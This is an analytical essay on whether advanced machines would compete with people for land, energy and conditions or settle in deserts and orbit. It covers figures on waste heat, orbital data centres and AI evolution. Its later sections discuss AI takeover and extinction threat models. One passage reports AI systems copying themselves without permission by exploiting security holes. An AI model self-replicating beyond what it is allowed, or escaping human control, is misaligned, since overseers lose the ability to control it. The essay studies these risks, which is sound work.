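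Even the highest of these totals, 220 billion gallons, is only about three days' worth of American irrigation. Irrigation consumed about 73 billion gallons a day in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey.

Machines and people can both use energy to make up for a lack of fresh water. Data centres can cool their chips with sealed loops and fans, which usually takes more electricity, and can draw their power from wind or solar panels, which use hardly any water. People can desalinate seawater for about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. Supplying drinking water this way takes little energy, since a person drinks only two or three litres a day. But growing a person's food takes around 3,000 litres a day, most of it rain. Replacing all of that with desalinated water would take about 10 kilowatt-hours a day, which is about the average person's current share of the world's electricity. A shortage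 of water, like a shortage of land, can therefore become a shortage of energy, the resource that machines most obviously need.

Bodies and machines differ most in the metals and minerals they need. A body needs small amounts of iron and zinc, and crops need phosphorus and potassium. Nothing can replace phosphorus in a living cell. Machines need silicon, which is abundant in ordinary rock, along with copper, aluminium and smaller amounts of rarer metals such as gallium. There is some overlap, since one common type of lithium battery contains phosphate, and the IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. If machines took all the copper in the world, foragers would hardly be affected, but a modern city would be disrupted at once because copper carries its electricity. The city could switch to aluminium for most purposes, with thicker cables.

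The current shortages are in manufactured parts. The IEA expects the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027, and the firms that make it also make the memory in phones and laptops. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so anyone building a power station for a town has to wait longer for one. Shortages of this kind end when someone builds more factories. They can still do harm, but they are poor evidence about a world in which machines' demand approaches the total supply of land or energy.

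### Whether cleverer systems want different things

A defender of separate niches can accept all these figures and say that they describe machines at an early stage. *Economic topology ASI and the separation equilibrium* takes this position, replying to sceptics that higher intelligence typically values different classes of resource. In its example, bacteria "value" carbon, while people value money, love and internet memes. It argues that a superintelligence would likewise lose interest in what people live on. The post also warns against trying to keep such machines inside the human economy, because this would force them to compete for human resources when they would otherwise have moved on to different ones.

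People came to want money and memes, but they still need carbon, including food. Supplying the new wants has taken a great deal of land, metal and fuel, and even memes depend on data centres. One of the commenters mentioned earlier brought up farming and strip-mining for this reason. A forager's food and firewood came to a few hundred watts, a small fraction of what the average person uses now.

The author concedes the history but answers that many organisms have survived even the harshest human farming, so people should aim to be equally adaptable. Rats and weeds do live well on farms, but most of the large animals that once lived on the same land don't, which is less encouraging.

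The same commenter also points out that people need many things a superintelligence would probably want. The author agrees, especially about the early stages, when the machines' technology is still roughly like ours, but replies that later machines may want things we can't yet conceive of. Meanwhile, the author suggests, people could find substitutes where needs overlap, for instance by building aircraft out of wood composites instead of aluminium. This would require people to do the substituting, though they are less able to do so than machines, and growing wood also takes land.

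The author's other answer is that the Earth is only 0.0003% of the mass-energy in the solar system, so people need only make it slightly harder to take apart than everything else. The figure is right, but nearly all the rest is in the Sun. Machines that start out on the Earth would find its crust much easier to reach than most of the remainder. The next section discusses how far that would keep them here.

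AI's own energy use offers some more direct evidence. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold every year. Total use has still risen, because people run far more tasks, and because reasoning, video and work by autonomous agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. People drive this demand, so it doesn't show what a superintelligence would want, but it does suggest that AI systems may well use more energy in total as they become more efficient.

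Wants sometimes reach a limit. American farms nearly tripled their output between 1948 and 2021 while using less land, which was possible partly because people can eat only so much. A machine with a goal it could finish, or one that gained little from each further unit of energy, might also stop seeking more resources. This seems the best version of the separation argument, but it depends on the machine's goals, and greater intelligence doesn't by itself give a machine goals it can finish.

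### Conditions as well as resources

Hutchinson's definition of a niche has axes for conditions as well as for resources. Organisms don't use up temperature, for example, but a population can grow only within a certain range of temperatures. Machines can therefore deprive people of their niche by changing the conditions, even if they take none of people's food, land or water. In the competition equations, people can die out even when α is zero, if the human carrying capacity K_H falls as the number of machines M rises.

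People need a fairly narrow range of conditions. The air has to be about a fifth oxygen. A healthy person at rest in the shade will die within hours if the air is so hot and humid that sweat no longer cools the skin, and crops fail well before that. Chips can run at 80°C or more, and they don't need oxygen, which slowly corrodes the metal around them. An indifferent AI would have its own reasons to keep some conditions stable, since floods and storms damage machines as well as houses, but it could let the temperature and the makeup of the air drift much further than people could survive.

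Waste heat is the simplest case to calculate. Almost all the energy that a machine uses ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and its temperature stays roughly steady because it radiates the same amount back into space. Suppose that machines running on nuclear power added another 1%, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. The Earth would warm until it radiated 1% more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a 1% increase in radiation needs only about a quarter of a per cent increase in temperature:

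ΔT ≈ (T / 4) × (ΔP / P) = (255 / 4) × 0.01 ≈ 0.6 K

Here T is 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth radiates as seen from space, P is the power it absorbs and ΔP is the added heat. The figure leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposing darker ground. The added heat is about 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 60% of the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists expect a doubling to cause about 3°C of warming in the long run, so with feedbacks the machines would cause closer to 1.8°C. If they added 10% of P, the warming would be about 6 K before feedbacks.

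This is a long way off. An extra 1% is about 60 times all the energy that people now use, and about 22,000 times what data centres used in 2025. At the growth rate the IEA expects up to 2030, which roughly doubles consumption every five years, data centres would reach that level in just over 70 years. If the whole sector grew by 50% a year, as its AI-focused part did in 2025, it would take about 25 years. Something would probably interrupt growth like that, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that machines that multiplied freely could alter the climate within a human lifetime.

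For now, carbon dioxide warms the planet far more than waste heat does. All the heat that people release averages about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the carbon dioxide they have added to the air traps a little over 2 watts. The IEA expects annual emissions from data centres to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the global electricity sector's emissions that year.

Solar panels on the ground add much less heat than reactors do, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the panels absorb but the ground would have reflected. Farmland reflects about 20% of sunlight and a panel about 10%, so the panel absorbs an extra 10% while turning perhaps 20% into electricity. Each watt of electricity therefore adds about half a watt of heat. On pale desert, which may reflect 30% or more, a panel adds about one watt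 of heat per watt of electricity, and over dark forest it adds almost none. A nuclear plant releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity, since it loses two-thirds of its heat in generation.

But machines that avoided warming the planet in this way would need a lot of land. At 10 watts per square metre, generating 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would take 120 million square kilometres of solar farms, about four-fifths of Earth's land. So a very large machine population on Earth would put pressure on people through either heat or land use. Only machines in orbit could avoid both, by radiating their heat straight into space.

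### The oxygen precedent

Life has changed the planet's conditions before, most drastically through cyanobacteria, the first organisms to split water for photosynthesis. They used sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, and released oxygen as waste. For perhaps hundreds of millions of years, dissolved iron and volcanic gases absorbed the oxygen. About 2.4 billion years ago they could no longer absorb all of it, and it began to build up in the air. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then living. It also destroyed methane, which had probably helped keep the planet warm, and many geologists think the loss of methane contributed to a series of severe ice ages.

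Cyanobacteria needed nothing used by the microbes that fed on hydrogen or sulphur compounds in dark mud, but they still harmed those microbes. In that respect, they are a closer parallel than Gause's test tubes to what people might fear from machines. The plants of the Late Devonian, mentioned earlier, are a smaller example of this.

The rise of oxygen is an imperfect precedent. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbes died out, because microbes leave few distinguishable fossils, though writers often call the episode a mass extinction. Many microbes that couldn't tolerate oxygen survived in mud, in deep water and eventually in animals' guts, where their descendants still live. A microbe needs only a tiny refuge, but people would need one large enough to farm. The change was also very slow, and it made animals possible. People would have a chance to notice rising heat or falling oxygen and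 respond, provided they still had the power to.

### Landry and Ellen's argument

Cyanobacteria had no plan to change the air. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the AI Safety Camp research programme, think that machines would also end up changing the planet without planning to, and that it would eventually kill everyone. They call the process "substrate needs convergence", the substrate being the physical material that a system consists of. The argument runs roughly as follows:

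1. Machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves without people would consist of a great many parts, and each part would need certain conditions in order to work and to be replaced.
2. The parts and their software would vary, through errors, learning and redesign, and so would their effects on their surroundings.
3. Variants whose effects happened to help them last, or helped produce more of them, would become more common.
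4. Over time the machines would therefore shift their surroundings towards whatever conditions suit hardware.
5. Those conditions differ from the ones people need, so eventually people could not live in them.
6. No control system could prevent this, because it would have to detect, predict and correct all the relevant effects faster than they spread.

This differs from the usual worry about an indifferent AI because the third step would favour such variants whatever the machines were trying to do. Landry and Ellen think even machines that wanted to protect people would fail in the end.

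Critics mostly attack the third and sixth steps. Natural selection needs variation that offspring inherit, but computers can copy a file exactly, check the copy against the original and discard it if they differ. A careful system might therefore have very little inherited variation for selection to act on. Landry and Ellen answer that checking the code doesn't check its effects in the world, which combine in ways that no test covered. But a controller might not need to follow every effect. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking individual air molecules, and machines could perhaps protect people by keeping a few quantities, such as temperature and the levels of oxygen and the main poisons, within limits. Landry and Ellen can reply that the controller also consists of parts, and that selection would act on those too.

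The body gives some idea of how strong that reply is. Selection among human cells favours those that multiply faster than their neighbours, which is how cancer starts. Yet bodies suppress most such cells for decades, and animals have lasted for more than 500 million years. So control can last a very long time without being perfect, even though the cells that maintain it are under selection themselves.

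The fifth step also needs more support than it usually gets. Silicon melts at 1,414°C and chip factories use very poisonous gases, but the factories keep the heat and the gases inside sealed equipment, and people work a few metres away. Machines would have to benefit from letting such conditions spread, or at least find that containing them wasn't worth the effort. Waste heat is a better example than anything in a chip factory, since every machine produces it and none can store it for long. Landry and Ellen have identified a pressure that could act on machines whatever their goals, but they have not shown that it must overcome every attempt to resist it.

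## Whether machines would settle in deserts and space

Machines could avoid much of this competition by operating where people don't live. Solar panels work well in deserts and better in orbit. Several writers have predicted that machines would move to such places, and a few companies are now trying to put data centres in orbit.

### Moravec's robot companies

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out the most detailed version of this idea in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He expects robots to do all the essential work by about the middle of this century. Automated companies would start out near cities. Once they employed nobody, they would look for cheaper sites, often in places that people find too hot, dry, poisonous or remote. People would never give robots the vote, and would use their own votes to tax the companies and pay themselves a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.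 Tax would become the companies' biggest expense.

To pay it, the companies must sell things to people, who can already get ordinary goods for very little. They therefore compete to invent new products, which requires enormous research projects. High taxes on large or dangerous plants push these projects into space. Moravec thinks the move would be fairly cheap, because sunlit vacuum is good for electronics, though it kills living things. A company could send a small "seed" to an asteroid, where it would use local rock and sunlight to grow to almost any size and then radio its designs back to Earth.

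Some parent companies later fail, leaving their space divisions without an owner. Moravec calls these orphans "Exes". He uses the same name for people who turn themselves into machines, who must give up their legal status and their right to live on Earth. Nobody taxes or supervises the Exes. They redesign themselves, specialise, trade, merge and absorb neighbours that fall behind. Parasites evolve to live off them. Moravec compares the scene to pond water under a microscope, with creatures that may be the size of planets. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, he called it "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and expected it to turn all the local materials into machines.

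In this story, the machines leave because voters make the Earth expensive for them. Other writers think they would leave anyway.

### Sunlight and the treeline

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, told a United Nations summit that AIs would realise that most resources lie outside "our thin film of biosphere", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports his prediction of trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. The physicist Frank Tipler argues in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that AIs will leave Earth and "never look back", because they have the whole universe to expand into while people are confined to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet.

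Schmidhuber is less reassuring. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he describes the machines' spread as beginning "from the biosphere". In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he expects many AIs to have goals that partly conflict with people's, and thinks physics and the available resources will determine which goals prevail.

Bardi thinks machines and people could divide the Earth as trees and grass divide a mountain. Trees usually shade out grass, but above a certain altitude the cold stops them from moving nutrients efficiently between roots and leaves, and only grass grows. Solar panels do best in places such as the Sahara, the Atacama and the Gobi, where few people live. They do worse in rainforests, in monsoon regions and above about 60° latitude. Bardi estimates that 30% to 40% of ice-free land suits people reasonably well but is bad for panels.

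Deserts have a lot of room. At 10 watts per square metre, solar farms covering the Sahara's 9 million square kilometres would produce about 90 terawatts. That is more than four times all the energy people now use, and over 1,600 times what data centres used in 2025. If data centres' consumption doubled every five years, it would take a little over fifty years to reach that output.

The comparison with a treeline is imperfect, because trees can't grow above the treeline and threaten the grass there, but solar panels work under clouds. Germany gets less than half as much sunlight per square metre as the Sahara, yet it had more than 100 gigawatts of panels by 2025. In Hutchinson's terms, cloudy farmland lies inside the machines' fundamental niche, and they would stay out of it only while they had better sites to use. Bardi acknowledges that machines could cover the cloudier regions too, but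 he relies on space being more attractive to them.

Even so, his forecast for people is rather bleak. The machines might keep land near the equator for mining, although he ranks wet tropical forest among the worst places for solar panels. About 40% of the world's people live in the tropics. People would have the temperate and polar regions. There would be fewer people, the good ores would be gone, and they might have to live by farming and recycling the ruins of earlier cities.

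### Energy, heat and the cost of launch

Sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. A satellite that follows the line between day and night can keep its panels in the light almost all the time. On flat ground in the Sahara, sunlight averages about 280 watts per square metre over day and night, and in Germany about 125. A panel in orbit therefore gets about five times as much light as one in the Sahara and eleven times as much as one in Germany. Bardi puts the effective advantage at ten to fifteen times, partly because he assumes only 200 watts per square metre at the best sites on Earth.

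To leave the Earth altogether, an object needs a speed of about 11,200 metres per second. The minimum energy per kilogram is:

½v² = ½ × 11,200² ≈ 63 million joules (63 MJ)

The minimum energy for one kilogram to leave the Earth is about 17 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than two dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Reaching a low orbit takes a little over half as much energy. Slava Turyshev's *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates that an orbiting computer needs 34 to 59 kilograms of spacecraft for each kilowatt it supplies to its chips. At 40 kilograms, the minimum energy to leave the Earth is about 2,500 MJ, which a kilowatt of solar power provides in 29 days.

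Rockets use far more energy than the minimum. SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane per launch. If it carries 200 tonnes, that is about 250 MJ per kilogram of cargo, and the satellite would take about four months to generate that energy. So a shortage of energy is unlikely to keep machines on Earth.

Moravec was only partly right that vacuum suits electronics. Nothing rusts there, but there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. Turyshev works out the size of the radiator from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which relates the heat a surface radiates to its temperature:

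A = P / (εησT⁴ − q)

Here A is the radiator's area, P is the heat it must shed, T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), ε measures how well the surface radiates, η is the fraction of its view that is open to space, and q is the heat it absorbs from its surroundings. Turyshev takes T = 350 (77°C), ε = 0.9, η = 0.85 and q = 150 watts per square metre. Each square metre then emits 651 watts and absorbs 150, for a net loss of 501. A satellite whose chips use 1 megawatt has to shed 1.25 megawatts, because its other equipment also uses power. It needs about 2,500 square metres of radiator, roughly a third of a football pitch.

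The same satellite needs about 5,600 square metres of solar panels, so cooling is a large requirement but not the largest. Chips that tolerate higher temperatures would make cooling easier. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, raising the radiator from 350 to 400 kelvin would cut its area by about 40%, ignoring absorbed heat.

Radiation in space also damages chips, but perhaps not enough to rule out using them there. Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam to imitate conditions in orbit. According to Kees van Berkel's *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), the expected dose with shielding was about 750 rad over five years, which Google's engineers considered acceptable.

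Launch prices are a more serious obstacle for now. On the ground, the buildings, power supply and cooling for a kilowatt of computing cost $10,000 to $40,000, not counting the chips. Turyshev calculates that a spacecraft weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt would match that only if building and launching it cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Launch alone costs about $3,400 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9.

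Van Berkel expects Starship to cut the price of launch to $200 a kilogram. He estimates that launching a gigawatt of computing would then cost $2 billion, which is small beside the $35 billion to $60 billion that a complete gigawatt data centre costs on the ground. However, his estimate relies on Elon Musk's claim that each tonne of satellite will supply 100 kilowatts, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At Turyshev's higher weights, the launches would cost $7 billion to $12 billion, which still looks affordable if Starship reaches that price. Engineers may also find lighter designs. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes thousands of panels that each combine solar cells, a computer and a radiator.

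### Computing in orbit so far

Moravec expected companies to be squeezed into space around 2100, long after robots had taken over paid work. Firms have started moving computing there much earlier, though on a tiny scale. In May 2025, the Chinese company Adaspace launched 12 satellites with computers on board. In November 2025, the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that draws about 700 watts, and used it to run and train small language models.

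Planned projects are far larger. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites, and that Google's Project Suncatcher could begin launches in 2027. Google's design has 81 satellites linked by lasers, all flying within a kilometre of a central point. Axiom Space is also working on orbital data centres, according to *When to compute in space* (2025).

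SpaceX, which took over Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, has the most ambitious plan. It applied that January to launch up to a million satellites. A Federal Communications Commission notice (FCC, 2026) quotes the company calling this the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use the Sun's full power. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) argues that "abundant solar energy and radiative cooling" would let the company meet the growing demand for AI.

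The commission approved the system, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. Each satellite would measure 70 to 75 metres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Six days later, Nvidia announced a computer for the satellites, Kyber Galaxy. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) describes it as a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system redesigned for space. Other companies' spacecraft may also use it, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

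The licence doesn't mean that the satellites will fly soon. In *Starmind*, Glenn Canales (2026) says the licence requires only one satellite by November 2033, though Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) reports that all one million must be up by 2040. In *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, Griessel (2026) says some orbital computing could arrive by 2027. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work at Viasat, which opposed the licence, but the launch figures partly support his forecast.

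If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, a million would supply 100 gigawatts, almost as much as the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. But regulators have approved or cleared only about 145 Starship launches a year, by Canales's count, and the rocket has reached orbit twice. At 200 tonnes each, 145 launches could carry 29,000 tonnes a year. With Turyshev's weights, that would be enough for 0.5 to 0.9 gigawatts of computing. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so the fleet would level off at 2.5 to 4.3 gigawatts, or 2% to 4% of the IEA's figure for 2030. With Musk's weights, the share would be about 13%. Both shares assume that Starship carries nothing else.

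SpaceX aims to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches annually. It warns in its filing for investors that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine". *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes a belt of thousands of 10-megawatt data centres around the Earth. About 5,000 of them would use as much power as the world's data centres do now.

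The kind of computing matters too. Van Berkel thinks satellites could answer users' queries economically, because one satellite could handle a query by itself. Training a large model is harder, since thousands of racks of chips must keep exchanging results. He compares how much data can pass between the two halves of an 8,000-rack data centre and between the two halves of a cube of 8,000 satellites. The data centre's cables carry 28,800 terabytes a second, while lasers like those on current Starlink satellites would carry about 10. Google hopes for links a hundred times faster, but the satellites would still have only about a thirtieth of the data centre's capacity. Van Berkel concludes that even ten years looks optimistic for training the largest models affordably in orbit. AI-assisted engineering could shorten that time, but at first the machines in orbit would probably depend on models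 trained on the ground.

### Growing up on Earth

Even if most machines eventually operate in space, the first ones will be on Earth. They will use its power stations and factories, and build their rockets and solar panels from its metals. Competition with people could therefore peak before most machines leave.

The height of the peak depends on how much the machines need to take with them. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a terawatt of orbital computing would weigh 40 million tonnes, more than half the aluminium the world smelts in a year. If a small seed could grow on an asteroid, as Moravec supposed, most of the construction would happen there. But the seed would have to make chips, and today's chip factories depend on thousands of suppliers. Perhaps the Earth would supply the chips, which are light, while the Moon and the asteroids supplied the metal. Escaping the Moon takes only about 2.8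 MJ per kilogram, and escaping Ceres, the largest asteroid, about 0.13. Dividing the supply this way would lower the peak, but it would also give machines a reason to keep chip factories on Earth.

Long-run coexistence would not help people who die during the transition. The competition equations predict where two populations end up, and they allow a shrinking population to recover once the pressure eases. But the world's grain stores hold roughly four months' supply. If machines took most of the farmland for even a year, returning it afterwards would be too late for most people. A temporary shortage of copper or computer memory would be much easier to survive. So defenders of separation need to show both that machines would eventually leave and that they would spare food production during the build-up.

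### Keeping the Earth as well

Machines could expand into space without giving up the Earth. When some people spread out of Africa, others stayed behind, and machines that can copy themselves would have even less reason to choose between staying and leaving. xAI, now part of the company that wants to launch a million satellites, built its main data centres around Memphis and powered them partly with gas turbines.

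A better argument for separation is that new machines would go wherever computing was cheapest. If that was orbit, pressure on the Earth would ease without anyone giving anything up. Musk has estimated that orbit will be the cheapest place within two to three years, but in the four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, computing there costs from about 50% more than on the ground to over three times as much.

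Suppose builders would switch to orbit once computing on the ground cost 50% more. On van Berkel's figures, a gigawatt data centre costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, including $0.6 billion for energy. Electricity would have to become about eight to twelve times as expensive to raise the total cost over five years by half. Households would face similar prices long before moving the machines to orbit made financial sense.

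This probably explains why firms talk less about the price of power than about how long it takes to get. Turyshev measures the advantage of orbit against how long utilities take to connect a large new site. Szondy presents Starmind as a way to avoid the "physical and regulatory limitations" of building on the ground. This resembles Moravec's mechanism, with permits in place of taxes. It would push autonomous machines into space only if they also had to wait for permission.

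The proportion of machines that would leave Earth can also be misleading, because even a tiny fraction staying behind could take most of the room people need. If machines captured a thousandth of the Sun's output, or 3.8 × 10²³ watts, and kept only a billionth of that capacity on Earth, they would still use 380 terawatts here, about 19 times as much as people use now. Generating that with solar farms would take 38 million square kilometres, about four-fifths of the area that people farm.

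Machines in orbit could also affect people from a distance. Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave fine particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year changed temperatures in parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5°C. Musk's target of launching a million tonnes a year would eventually mean a hundred times as much material re-entering. Canales notes that the commission declined to carry out an environmental review. A vastly larger fleet could also dim the sunlight that crops depend on, unless the machines chose to leave a gap for light to reach the Earth.

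### What protects Moravec's Earth

Bardi and Tipler both offer arguments besides distance. Bardi expects machines to value some products of living cells, and he ends by arguing that a superior intelligence has to be benevolent. Tipler thinks AIs would have to be non-violent to cope with the extreme environments of space. But non-violence wouldn't be enough to protect people, since *P. aurelia* eliminated its rival in Gause's tubes without attacking it.

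In Moravec's essay, laws provide most of the Earth's protection. Only people can vote, and they use taxes to limit what companies do on Earth. They also build the law into each company's motives so that it doesn't want to cheat. "Police" clauses oblige law-abiding companies to join forces against outlaws, and people might extend these to defend the planet against threats from space. Antitrust rules break up any company that grows too large. Moravec didn't think the machines' own preferences would protect the Earth, and in 1999 he wrote that in a completely free market robots would price people out of existence.

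Some of his predictions make these protections look fragile. He expects the Exes to develop faster than the Earth's "tame economy", so the outlaws could outgrow the companies meant to police them. The laws built into former companies would matter less and less as those companies redesigned themselves. He thinks Exes would value a reputation for decency because they would live long and deal with one another repeatedly, but this would benefit people only if the Exes cared how others saw their treatment of people.

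The trouble could also start on Earth. Moravec predicts that companies competing for customers would learn enough about human psychology to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". The same customers vote on the companies' taxes, and he doesn't explain why they would keep voting against companies with that much influence over them.

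## Whether machines would spread into every niche, including the human one

In Moravec's story, the Exes specialise, trade and live off one another, and nearly all of this variety stays among the asteroids. Critics of the separation argument doubt that it would. A lineage that can copy and redesign itself keeps producing new forms, which compete mostly with each other because close relatives need the same things. A form that does badly in the best places can do better by using resources its relatives have left alone. If the first machines all settled in deserts and orbit, those resources would include farmland, rivers and city power grids. Sooner or later, some of their descendants would take up the human niche as well.

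This objection could hold even if most machines preferred the Sahara, because it requires only a few that don't. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, suggests that AI might do living things very little harm if both sides behave intelligently, because vastly different environments suit them best. But a machine may be able to live in many other places too, and machines in a crowded family may have to live in them. Landry and Ellen go furthest. They think selection among machines would end in human extinction, and *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes from their theory that the only way to be safe from artificial general intelligence is not to build it.

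The comparison between machines and evolving species is almost as old as Darwin's theory. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes an 1863 article in which the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Butler also wanted someone to sort machines into genera and species. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) credits a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin with predicting that artificial organisms could take control of their own evolution, which would then run far faster than biological evolution because each generation would pass on what it had learned.

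### How one finch became about eighteen species

Adaptive radiation usually starts with an opportunity, such as empty territory or a new ability. Between one and three million years ago, some small birds from the American mainland reached the Galápagos Islands, which had few other land birds. They spread from island to island, and each isolated population adapted to the local food. When two populations met again, they competed most for the foods they both ate, so birds with unusual beaks had an advantage. The original birds evolved into about eighteen species, known as Darwin's finches. Some crack large seeds, some feed on cactus, one uses twigs to pry grubs out of wood, and one drinks the blood of seabirds.

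Peter and Rosemary Grant measured how competition affected finches on the small island of Daphne Major. In 1977, a drought killed about 85% of the island's medium ground finches. The small seeds ran out first. Birds with deep beaks, which could crack the large, hard seeds, survived more often, so the average beak became deeper. In 1982, a bigger species, the large ground finch, began breeding on the island. By the time another severe drought came, in 2004, the large ground finches had eaten much of the supply of large seeds. This time the medium ground finches with large beaks were more likely to starve, and the average beak became smaller.

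Competition pushed the medium ground finches towards whatever the other species had left. Someone who expects coexistence can point out that this made the two species diverge, but critics fear that machines would also move into whatever was left.

### From finches to AI lineages

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. An adaptive radiation also needs an opportunity and a reason for relatives to diverge. For machines, the opportunity might be the ability to run mines and power plants without people.

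Copying is the easiest step for machines to match. A finch takes about a year to start breeding, while a computer can copy a program in minutes. Lo and Zhao report that in September 2026 OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and that they reached a solution in about 88 hours. People ordered those copies, but they may not always have to. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security holes to copy themselves without permission.

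Variation takes more work. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that many AI models are monolithic and can't generate variants by themselves, and that selection alone makes a population more alike. Engineers supply the variation by retraining models and rewriting the software around them. Hendrycks expects plenty of variation, because armies, companies and individuals will all adapt AI agents to their own purposes. AI systems have also begun to produce variants of themselves. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrite their own code and keep the versions that do well on programming tests.

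For now, selection happens mainly through deployment, as people decide which systems to run and how many copies to make. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, defines an AI's fitness as the computing power that people give to its descendants. If every descendant is an exact copy, the average fitness of the population rises in each generation by:

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄

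Here f̄ is the average fitness and Var(f) is the variance in fitness, a measure of how much the lineages differ. Suppose half the lineages make 1 copy per round and half make 1.2. The average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the average rises by about 0.009 in the first round. It keeps rising until almost every system belongs to the faster lineages and almost no variation is left.

Redesign adds a second term to this equation, the average difference in fitness between descendant and parent. In living things this term is usually negative, because most mutations are harmful. AIs that designed their own successors could make it strongly positive or negative, and Harris shows that fitness could even fall towards zero. He then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. Under these assumptions,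 the population ends up concentrated at the highest fitness it can reach.

This is roughly the opposite of a radiation. It happens because Harris gives each program a fixed fitness, regardless of how many others do the same thing, whereas a finch does worse as more birds eat the same seeds. Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, the web browser, also ended in convergence. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. A billion people can use one browser without depleting it, so software firms have little reason to avoid a popular design.

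Electricity and land do run out, so competition for them is more likely to push machines into new places. Suppose a machine in an empty desert earns 10 units a day, and each million machines already there reduce that by 1. A machine on farmland earns 4. The first six million machines do best in the desert, but after that a newcomer does just as well on farmland. Ecologists call this pattern the ideal free distribution. The data-centre developers who have turned to on-site gas are already doing something similar. Under this pattern, machines would move onto farmland only if the better sites became crowded, and the Sahara would take a long time to fill. But a shortage of rockets or cables could make those sites expensive to reach long before they were full.

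A lineage might also do better by keeping some members in a second-best place. In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual takes one of two actions, and a random event that affects everyone decides which action succeeds. Those who chose correctly leave m offspring and the rest leave none. If a fraction f of the lineage takes the first action, and that action succeeds with probability p, the lineage's long-run growth rate is:

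log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. Suppose the first action is to settle in orbit and the second is to stay on Earth, and that orbit is the right choice in 99 generations out of 100. The lineage then grows fastest with 1% of its members on Earth. If it sent everyone to orbit, it would die out the first time orbit was the wrong choice. The model exaggerates the need to hedge, since few real mistakes destroy everyone who makes them. Still, solar storms and colliding satellites are dangers in orbit, so some lineages might well keep a reserve on Earth.

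### Five hundred lineages

Suppose there are 500 AI lineages, and each has a 1% chance of ever entering the human niche. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one enters is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and on average five do. To keep the overall chance below 1%, each lineage's chance would have to be less than about 1 in 50,000. Having fewer lineages doesn't help much if the risk recurs. Five lineages that each had a 1% chance every year would be just as likely to produce an entrant within a century.

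These numbers are only illustrative, and independence is a doubtful assumption. Lake Victoria in East Africa dried out and refilled about 15,000 years ago, and has since gained around 500 species of cichlid fish. Different species eat algae, snails, insects, other fish and other fishes' scales, but none lives on land. If each had an independent 1% chance of coming ashore, we would expect about five to have done it. Their chances aren't independent, though, because they all have gills and fins, so the same obstacles keep them all in the water.

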